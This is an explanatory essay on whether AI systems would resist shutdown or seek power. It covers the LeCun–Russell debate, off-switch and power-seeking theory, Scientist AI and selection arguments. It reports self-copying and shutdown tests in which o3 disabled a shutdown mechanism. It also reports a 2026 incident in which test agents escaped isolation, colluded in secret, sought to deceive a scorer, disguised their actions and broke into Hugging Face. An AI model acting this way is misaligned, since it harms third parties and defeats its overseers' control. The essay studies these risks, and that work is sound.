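LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where several prominent researchers argued about it in the comments. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described a toy problem in which a robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and its only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off.

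Suppose the robot can disable its own off switch. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9. If it disables the switch, it is sure to deliver the coffee but loses c in the process, which leaves 1 − c. Disabling the switch is therefore better for the robot whenever c is less than 0.1. With a 1% risk, c would have to be less than 0.01. Russell could say "however small" because his robot loses nothing by pressing its button.

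LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and we can turn it off.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. They would also have to be incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding safeguards later.
4. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
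5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first two replies work well for a single cup of coffee. If the designers penalize the robot 0.5 for disabling the switch, it gets 0.5 by disabling it and expects 0.9 by leaving it alone. But suppose the robot's job is to bring coffee every morning for 100 days, and being switched off today would end the job. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 90 cups on average, and disabling it is worth 100 − 0.5 = 99.5, so the same penalty no longer deters the robot. The designers could raise the penalty, but they would have to know roughly how much the robot stood to gain, and they would need a penalty for every other way of avoiding shutdown, such as hiding.

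Zador questioned whether disabling people is the best plan, since they may retaliate unless the robot is all-powerful. If people will certainly switch the robot off after a failed attempt, and trying has no other downside, the robot in the example should try only if its chance of failure is below 10%. This is reassuring about weak machines, but less so about machines that can expect to succeed. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have countless alternatives to killing anyone, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

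Russell's toy problem proves that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without having a survival instinct, but it doesn't show how often real machines will be in that position. LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason anyone would build such cars.

Russell thought people were already building machines with bad objectives. LeCun had cited Facebook's decision, several years earlier, to stop maximising clicks as an example of how easily people can correct a bad objective. Russell saw the same case as an example of competent people putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both descriptions seem fair. Facebook could correct its mistake because its software did nothing to protect the old objective, whereas Bostrom's machine would have a reason to protect its own.

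Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thought the disagreement came down to whether we can give machines the right objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept that risk. He also worried that even if there were ways to make AI safe, someone might fail to use them out of greed or carelessness.

Another of LeCun's replies has aged less well. He said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then did its task without regard to any objective. Engineers still do most of the training in advance, but agents now look for new strategies for days at a time.

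### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, describes a robot that is designed to do what a person would like but is uncertain what that is. It can go ahead with its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, so the person can switch the robot off.

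Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the person wants coffee, in which case fetching it is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that fetching it would be a mistake worth −4, perhaps because the only way to the kitchen is across a freshly varnished floor. Going ahead is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.9 on average, because a person who always chooses correctly will let the robot go ahead in the good case and stop it in the bad one. The table compares this robot with one that has no doubts.

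| Robot's belief about fetching the coffee | Goes ahead | Switches itself off | Waits, and the person never errs | Waits, and the person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly worth 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 90% chance of 1, 10% chance of −4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.77 |

The original coffee robot treated the person at the switch as an obstacle. The uncertain robot benefits from having that person there, because they know about the floor. It will wait for their decision as long as they choose wrongly less than about 31% of the time. The certain robot has no reason to wait, since waiting gains it nothing even if the person is always right and leaves it worse off if the person is sometimes wrong.

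Much therefore depends on how uncertain the robot is about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too sure of what an irrational person wants has less incentive to let them switch it off. If the robot is too unsure, it will keep asking and be of little use. A robot that learns from experience may also start out suitably uncertain and then become more confident, which gives it less reason to defer to people.

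Another way to stop a robot from resisting shutdown is to reward it for being switched off, but if the reward is too large, the robot will try to get itself switched off. This would happen if, for example, coffee were worth 1 and shutdown 1.2. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for a machine that is safe to switch off. It must shut down when told to, it must not prevent or cause the use of the switch, and it must do its job well the rest of the time.

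The off-switch game also assumes that engineers can make a robot that wants to do what people would like. The agent that ran past the coin shows that training can produce a goal its designers didn't intend. If a robot had learned to want coffee delivered regardless of what people thought, asking permission would only put the delivery at risk.

### Whether most goals favour power

Russell's robot had one particular goal. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved theorems about how many possible goals would give a machine reason to seek power. *What are the power-seeking theorems?* explains that the theorems define the power of a situation as the best return an agent could get from it, averaged over a wide range of reward functions. An agent in a powerful situation is well placed to achieve many different goals.

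Suppose an agent can turn left, which leads only to outcome A, or right, where it can choose between B, C and D. If each outcome's reward is drawn at random from the same range, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so turning right is best in three cases out of four. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A is worth 0.5 on average and the best of B, C and D is worth 0.75. The agent therefore has more power if it turns right. If A is shutdown and staying on leads to a thousand possible outcomes instead of three, staying on is best for about 99.9% of reward functions.

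In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. One limitation, already clear from the example, is that developers don't choose reward functions at random. A developer who wants the agent to turn left can pick one of the quarter that favour doing so. The theorems also concern what would be best for an agent, but training often produces agents that don't do it. In a review on his website, turntrout, Turner drew a similar lesson from the Facebook debate. He thought the participants should have discussed how *likely* it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a machine will learn to seek it, given the objectives it might really have.

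The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considered agents with randomly chosen desires in "Instrumental Divergence". He found that rational agents would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and prefer options that give them more choices later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other things on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligent machines would cause a catastrophe.

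Thorstad objects to a different step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Bostrom argues that because certain things would increase an agent's chance of achieving its goal, many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad replies that agents have several goals, and aren't always willing to sacrifice all the others for one. A woman who wants to grow prize leeks would have a better chance if she took over her neighbours' gardens, but she doesn't, because she also wants to get on with her neighbours and stay out of court. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that machines will want power so much that they will accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to get it.

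In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that the claim will help us predict much. We often can't tell which option gives an agent more power unless we already know a good deal about what it wants. A fishing boat gives you more power than a library card if you want fish, but less if you want to learn Greek. But Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could get both the boat and the library wouldn't have to choose between them.

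Whether a machine's goal gives it a reason to resist people depends on how long its task lasts, how easily it could get away with resisting, and what other goals it has. Zador and LeCun were right that intelligence doesn't in itself make a machine ambitious. But even a machine that never evolved can have a reason to avoid shutdown, and engineers need to make sure it has better reasons to allow it.

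### Tests of shutdown and self-copying

Geoffrey Hinton thinks today's models already resist shutdown. In a lecture at the Royal Institution in July 2025, he described a chatbot that learned its developers were going to replace it with a different version on another server, and copied itself to that server. He said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down."

The essayist in Quanta Magazine looked up the transcripts of a similar test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. The researchers had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They then let it find company emails saying that it was about to be replaced because the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy. The emails also described how it might copy itself.

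The transcripts are good evidence against the model having a survival instinct, but not against Bostrom's argument, because he predicts this behaviour from a machine with a single overriding goal. When the essayist asked Hinton about the story, Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's published safety report on Claude 4. He then gave Bostrom's argument that survival is a means to other goals. But in the lecture he had also made the much stronger claim that these systems "want to survive like we do".

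Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the essayist that the argument is wrong about how intelligence works. If you ask someone to get you a cup of coffee, they don't try to accumulate all the resources in the world or make sure nobody can stop them. LeCun made a related point in the Facebook debate, saying that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do.

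Mitchell is right that intelligent agents needn't be single-minded. But people who fetch coffee also care about other things, such as their friends and their reputation, and usually nobody is trying to stop them. A machine would behave as they do only if its training gave it similar concerns to weigh against fetching the coffee. Apollo prompted the model to ignore everything else, so its experiment tested what happens without those concerns. This is useful to know because an impatient user might easily type that nothing else matters.

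Palisade Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in 2025 that was closer to ordinary work. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. No prompt told them to succeed at all costs. OpenAI's model o3 disabled the shutdown mechanism in many runs, and in a few it did so even though the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. The models had also been told to finish the problems, so they may have put one instruction ahead of another, which would explain the result without a survival instinct.

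### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents did serious damage outside a staged test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when some of them escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated separately for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

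Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. The instructions told it to use only one specified weakness. But the test's creators estimate that in roughly 30% to 40% of the programs, that weakness could not yield the flag. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198.

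The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

METR used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one:

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
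|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access or credentials that might be useful to the group | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents sought information about the scorer because they had already found a shortcut to the flags. They had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the permitted weakness, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not included that check, so agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

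These figures are rough because METR's team had six days at OpenAI to review over a thousand very long transcripts. They relied heavily on AI to read them and did not have time to check the classifications in detail. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent also disguised what it was doing, though the examples the team found were small tests. But OpenAI also concluded that the attempt to cheat on the tasks was a main cause of the incident.

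This account does not require a survival instinct. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own attempts, so that the others could learn about the scorer. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." We would not expect this of a machine that wanted to survive as we do, but Bostrom would expect it of an agent that values its survival only as a means, since such an agent has little reason to keep going once its own task is hopeless.

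Instrumental convergence also helps explain why the agents sought access and credentials. OpenAI says that some agents stopped working out how to complete their own tasks and began gathering whatever might be useful to the group. Many had no clear plan for how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and seem to have acted on the chance that they would find something useful.

The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to trace back to their tasks. They shared discoveries that did not raise their own scores, and METR noticed no free-riding. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because it had trained models to work in teams in other settings. If the helpfulness has the same source, it may have been a goal of the agents' own, like the habit of running past the coin.

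The agents' behaviour also bears on Thorstad's objection. They did have other considerations. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and a few refused to take part. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped it. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. Other goals make a machine safer only if it gives them enough weight, and many of these agents seem to have given more weight to what the rest of the group was doing.

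LeCun could fairly point out that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT set-up made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI also says that its monitoring software, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These are the company's own findings, but they support LeCun's view that safeguards can make a great difference.

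The incident doesn't support LeCun's suggestion that only stupid or incompetent people would leave out such safeguards. OpenAI had isolated the agents and told them which method to use, and had reasons for not using the other safeguards. The incident also complicates LeCun's idea of using one machine to police another. METR's team did much of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

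The agents spent days finding ways around whatever stood between them and a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test they were taking, because they inferred that it might have information they could use. Someone who accepts claim (3), that what has no motivation will not turn against people, might call this a malfunction, and it was one in the sense that nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen. But it was unlike a brake failure, because a car stopped by a wall doesn't look for another way to keep going.

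## Whether AI without goals would be harmless and would stay that way

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a passing score. Suppose instead that a system has no goals, either its own or ones people gave it, and only answers questions. Such a system won't turn against people, so claim (3) is true of it. But its answers could help people do harm as easily as good, and its mistakes could cause accidents.

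### Harms that need no machine motive

People could use an AI without goals to pursue harmful goals of their own. Harvey blamed the risks of AI entirely on its users, which is more plausible for this kind of AI than for an agent. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a system they hope will have no goals, but they accept that it "could still be misused" and say that access to it will need limits. For example, someone who wants to make LSD might ask it what an expert chemist would do in their position.

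A lack of goals could make misuse easier. Someone planning a large crime usually needs helpers, who may refuse or go to the police. A system that pursues nothing has no reason to do either. It would refuse a request only if somebody had built in the refusal, and whoever controls the system may be able to remove it.

An AI without goals can also do harm by making mistakes. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that self-driving cars and coding agents already make harmful mistakes faster than people can check their work. Relying on one system everywhere makes its mistakes harder to catch. Suppose each radiologist in a country misses 2% of tumours, and a new system misses 1%. If radiologists' mistakes are unrelated, a patient who sees two of them has a 0.04% chance that both will miss her tumour. If every hospital uses the new system, her second opinion will be the same as the first, so the chance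 is 1%, or 25 times as high, even though the system is better than any one radiologist.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower kind of harm. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and buy things. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. As AI takes over more of the work, that reason weakens, and people may lose their influence without any machine trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues think current trends and incentives could cause this even if no single advance in AI is transformative.

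Each step towards relying on AI may look sensible. A town council might adopt an AI system for judging planning applications because it is quicker and fairer than the staff. Ten years later, the staff might be unable to judge an application without it, and a resident who objects to a decision would have no one to persuade.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption is fair to question, since a bad enough failure might persuade people to stop relying on these systems. But people also keep relying on things that have failed them, as when governments rescued their banks in 2008 because they couldn't do without them.

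In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler worries most about systems that do just what people selected them to do. Companies chose social media algorithms that held people's attention, and these algorithms have produced addiction and polarisation despite having no aims of their own. Drexler expects AI systems to become very good at giving people what they appear to want, and thinks this could damage human judgement and values. He considers this danger at least as worrying as a rogue AI, and perhaps more insidious.

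### What the absence of goals removes

Drexler also says the usual argument that machines will seek power applies only to systems that *act* on final goals. A system can explain why a chess player protects her king without protecting anything itself. If it pursues no goals, it has no reason to resist shutdown, gather resources, hide its abilities or get around attempts to fix it.

The mistakes of an AI without goals are also less likely to combine to carry out a harmful plan. Suppose a scheme to steal money from a bank would succeed only if a monitoring system approved ten separate fraudulent transfers. If the system approves 5% of fraudulent transfers by mistake, and its errors are unrelated, the chance that it approves all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A system that wanted the scheme to succeed would approve all ten on purpose.

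This reassurance depends on the errors being unrelated. If the system has never seen this kind of fraud, it might approve every transfer for that reason. Even then, it would not be looking for new ways to help the thieves, so the bank could prevent a repeat by showing it examples of the fraud.

### Tools instead of agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people worried about dangerous AI agents were overlooking a safer design. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky thought a far more advanced "tool AI" could work the same way, finding the action most likely to achieve some result and showing it to a person without carrying it out.

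Showing someone an answer is also an action. A commenter in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* imagined a tool that looks for the cheapest way to rid a patient of a disease. It truthfully tells him that he will soon die in terrible pain, and he is so horrified that he kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Someone replied that such a system is still an agent in spirit, because it chooses its words for their effect. A tool would keep the search for an answer separate from the choice of how to present it.

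Drexler's earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, develops a similar idea, treating advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind. His 2025 essay explains why he expects most systems to remain like this. Like Zador and LeCun, he attributes animals' drive to survive to natural selection. But developers select a network's parameters for how well it performs tasks, and nothing in the process rewards the system for continuing to exist. Drexler thinks this produces *responsive agency*, which means applying intelligence to a task when somebody asks.

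Drexler's argument is more qualified than his essay's title. He accepts that language models learn human patterns such as self-preservation from their training text and may act on them in some contexts. He also says that reinforcement learning, commercial pressure and certain designs can make systems pursue goals. He calls this *contingent agency* because it depends on choices that developers could make differently.

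For large projects, Drexler suggests dividing the work as organisations do. Some systems would draw up plans, people would choose between them, other systems would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others would monitor the results. He says this would reduce the risks but not eliminate them. OpenAI had also given its agents a narrow task and limited access before they broke into Hugging Face, so the limits have to hold even when a system is looking for ways around them.

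### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a design for an AI system that doesn't look for ways around obstacles. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as "Scientist AI", and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The system's central component is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context.

The predictor aims to match the answer that Bayes' rule would give. If h is a hypothesis and e is some evidence, the rule is:

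P(h, given e) = P(e, if h is true) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the probability of h before we see the evidence. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and an inspector says it is sound. She says this about 90% of sound bridges and 30% of unsound ones. The probability that the bridge is sound rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. But if the bridge's owner would call it sound whatever its condition, his saying so leaves the probability at 0.5.

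To weigh evidence like this, the predictor needs data that records who said what. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, whether or not the text is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a claim that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The new system's data would record that a certain source made this claim in a certain context, and the predictor would have to work out whether it was true. The data would state only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven mathematics as facts. LawZero calls this *contextualisation*.

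Contextualisation should also stop the predictor from taking on the goals of the people in its training data. A language model trained on a tenant's letters learns to argue for the return of his deposit, whereas the predictor should learn only that tenants who want their deposits back write such letters.

The other main idea is to train the predictor without any feedback about the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this *consequence invariance* in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A chatbot trained on human ratings may learn to say whatever pleases the raters. The predictor's training would depend only on a fixed dataset and its initial assumptions, so it would not be rewarded for pleasing answers.

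Predictions that affect what they predict are a problem for this approach. Suppose a bank's customers stay calm if the predictor gives the bank a 5% chance of failing, and 5% is then correct. If the predictor gives 70% instead, enough customers withdraw their money to make 70% correct. Since either prediction would be correct, a system that wanted the bank to fail could choose 70% without lying.

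Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore ask only hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely the bank would be to fail *if* the system said 70%. They admit that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to such questions. When several predictions would each come true if made, they suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for instance by taking the one that commits least about the future. If that means the one nearest to 50%, the system will say 70%, and its indifference to what happens to the bank will probably cause the bank to fail.

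A guardrail could prevent this. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The software converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by more than a set threshold. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the prediction is withheld, which gives log-odds of −2.94. If announcing a 70% chance of failure would raise the actual chance to 70%, the log-odds would rise by 3.79 to 0.85. With a threshold of 1, the software would withhold the prediction.

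LawZero also plans to add a generator that proposes hypotheses and explanations for the predictor to judge. The generator can be biased or even misleading, as long as the predictor stays neutral. But unlike the curious agents that explored Montezuma's Revenge, the whole system would not act to gather more information. If two theories fitted the data equally well, it would average their predictions and leave people to decide whether to run an experiment.

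Agents trained in CoinRun learned a goal that nobody intended, and the predictor might acquire one too. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training rewards it. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would be dangerous even with its guardrail in place.

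Dangerous predictors may not be as rare as the proof assumes. A network that can predict a swindler's next move must contain something that can work out a good swindle. A fault that let this part influence the predictor's other answers might be much more likely than a coincidence of unrelated errors. Contextualisation should make such a fault less likely, but Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. LawZero was still building the system in March 2026. The proof also does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, which remain dangerous however neutral the predictor is.

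### The pull towards agents

The Scientist AI will not initiate experiments, so a person has to decide to run them, and a rival with an agent may already have done so. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. Agents are more useful because they can act without waiting for a person to approve each step. They also learn better because they can choose which data to study, which calculations to run and when to stop.

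Suppose a repair to a computer network takes 200 steps, each lasting a minute. An agent working alone finishes in a little over three hours. If a tool proposes the steps and a person spends ten minutes checking each one, the repair takes more than 36 hours. A company may well decide that the checks take too long, particularly if the person rarely finds anything wrong.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If somebody asks it for the best way to reach a goal, it should consider all the resources that the person has, and one of the best is the tool. So the best plan may be to let the tool act. This can happen even if the tool doesn't want to become an agent, as long as it gives good advice and the person follows it.

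According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, companies are already trying to make AI more agentic because their users want it and it makes business sense.

Gwern's argument is a good reason to expect people to build agents, as they already have, but not to expect tools to disappear. A judge might want a system that predicts how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but would not want it to decide the sentence, however much time that saved. People will probably keep using tools where they want to make the choice themselves, or where the law requires them to.

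It takes very little to turn a predictor into an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that agency rests on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the actions available to a system. A short program can supply the last two. Suppose the owner of a bakery writes a loop that lists possible actions, asks an honest predictor about each, and carries out whichever is most likely to lead to a profit this year:

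| Action | Chance of a profit | Chance of serious harm to someone |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise | 55% | 1% |
| Lower prices | 60% | 1% |
| Spread a rumour that a rival has rats | 80% | 60% |

The loop will spread the rumour. If the owner adds a guardrail that rejects any action with more than a 5% chance of serious harm, the loop will lower prices instead. As with the language model and the boat, the predictor and the loop together pursue a goal that the predictor alone does not. They could also have a reason to resist shutdown. If disabling the off switch raised the chance of a profit to 85%, the loop would disable the switch unless the guardrail classed doing so as a harm.

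Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor in an agent. Bengio hopes to use it this way himself. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes the predictor as a guardrail that would reject harmful actions by other people's agents, and says he aims to explore how it could serve as a foundation for safe agents.

Keeping the goal outside the network still has an advantage. The bakery's goal is in a line of code that an auditor can read and the owner can delete, whereas nobody could find the CoinRun agent's goal by reading the numbers in its network. The predictor will also give an undistorted forecast of what would happen if somebody deleted that line. But the owner can delete the guardrail just as easily, and may be tempted to if the bakery is losing money.

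Yann LeCun prefers to give machines explicit objectives from the start. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed an agent that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the actions that best meet its objectives. Engineers would write some of these objectives themselves, and training could not change those. LeCun argues that this would be safer than a language model, which has only learned to behave well and may stop doing so when given an unusual prompt.

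LeCun's design is quite close to the bakery's loop, and its objective includes limits on harm. LeCun and Bengio both want people to write the goals down instead of hoping training produces good ones. They differ more over whether a machine should normally have a goal at all. LeCun's agent would still face Russell's objection that people may write the wrong objective.

### Selection and domestication

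The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition might make machines selfish even if developers never intend it. Natural selection needs only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how widely the variants spread. AI systems vary, developers copy features from one version to the next, and customers' choices make some versions more common than others.

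Suppose 1% of assistants act without asking permission, and customers like the time this saves. If the ratio of these assistants to the rest grows by half with each round of releases, they will be in the majority after 12 rounds. This could happen even if nobody wanted assistants that ignore people and the assistants themselves wanted nothing.

Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI systems that help people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand. A system could be selfish by this definition without having any interest in itself. Concluding that it would have a survival instinct requires a further argument that selection rewards systems for surviving.

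Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the result depends on who controls the selection. Blind selection in the wild favours whatever reproduces, so it tends to produce creatures that look after themselves. Cattle farmers choose which animals breed, and they favour docile ones. Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated because companies and customers likewise want obedient, helpful systems. They agree that AI could become selfish if it reproduced without human control.

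In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw nearly the same distinction, between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but are much less confident that people will remain the breeders. Farmers mostly select for traits like milk yield, which don't affect how well they can control a cow, whereas developers select for intelligence, which may. Many people can also copy and modify a model once its developer has released it.

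In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that decades of selecting chess programs for skill haven't made them any harder to control. He also compares a market with many users to dog breeding, where thousands of people with different tastes produced many different breeds. Even breeding an AI for crime isn't blind selection, because the breeder chooses its traits on purpose.

The two sides also disagree about how close researchers now are to losing control of AI. Both discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents get picked. He seems right about this example, since an agent that fails the tests can't make copies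 of itself elsewhere.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes the better objection that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. If a system passes 3,000 tests without failing, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. With a million uses a day, it could still fail almost 1,000 times daily.

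In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but says that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genes. Those breeders also produced pugs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for flat faces. Dogs can't tell that they are being judged, but Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can now detect when somebody is testing them and change their behaviour. If developers retrain every system they catch deceiving them, as Boudry expects, they may end up favouring deception that they can't catch.

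A system that made copies of itself on other people's computers would come much closer to being feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security weaknesses to do so. Copying is one requirement for blind selection, although these systems had not evolved to spread. Once selection began, any attempt to wipe them out would favour the copies best at escaping, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

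Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral, either by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. He expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI hunting down feral AI. One of his readers adds that feral dogs still behave more like dogs than wolves, so AI bred for docility might stay somewhat docile. But selection would continue after the escape, and software can go through many generations in the time a dog takes to grow up.

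Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues go further and want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete".

### Machines that care about people

Geoffrey Hinton doubts that people can keep machines goal-free or obedient. He expects a superintelligent system to want to survive and gain more control, according to Fortune. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* explains that he based the idea on how a baby can guide its far more intelligent mother. He thinks people should relate to superintelligent AI as a child does to its mother, not as its boss.

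Hinton's proposal requires a machine whose final goal is that people do well. The machine doesn't need to have anything at stake for itself. If it reliably protected people, it would be just as useful to them if it felt nothing, though Boden would say that a machine can't care about anyone.

A machine that wanted people to do well could prevent some of the harm that a goal-free one allows. It would have its own reason to refuse a request for a poison, whereas a goal-free predictor has no reason to refuse unless people have added a guardrail. It might also warn doctors that they had begun to trust it too much. If it wanted people to do well more than it wanted to survive, it could accept being switched off for their sake.

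It is hard to give a machine exactly this goal. A machine that learned to care for people from their reactions might learn only to keep them smiling, much as the CoinRun agents learned only to go right. If it was determined to look after us but wrong about what was good for us, it might resist correction, just as a mother gives a toddler his medicine even when he objects. A predictor with no goal would at least not resist correction to protect a mistaken one.

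LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own idea and suggested building in both empathy and submission to humans. The two could conflict, so the designers would have to decide which came first. A machine that cared about a patient might want to overrule his decision to stop taking his medicine, and one that always submitted to its user would help a user who wanted to poison someone.

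Hinton's comparison also leaves out that children usually grow up, and that a good mother lets them decide more as they become able to manage without her. People would not be catching up with a superintelligent machine, so it might have less and less reason to let them decide. They could be safe and well looked after and still lose their influence, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.
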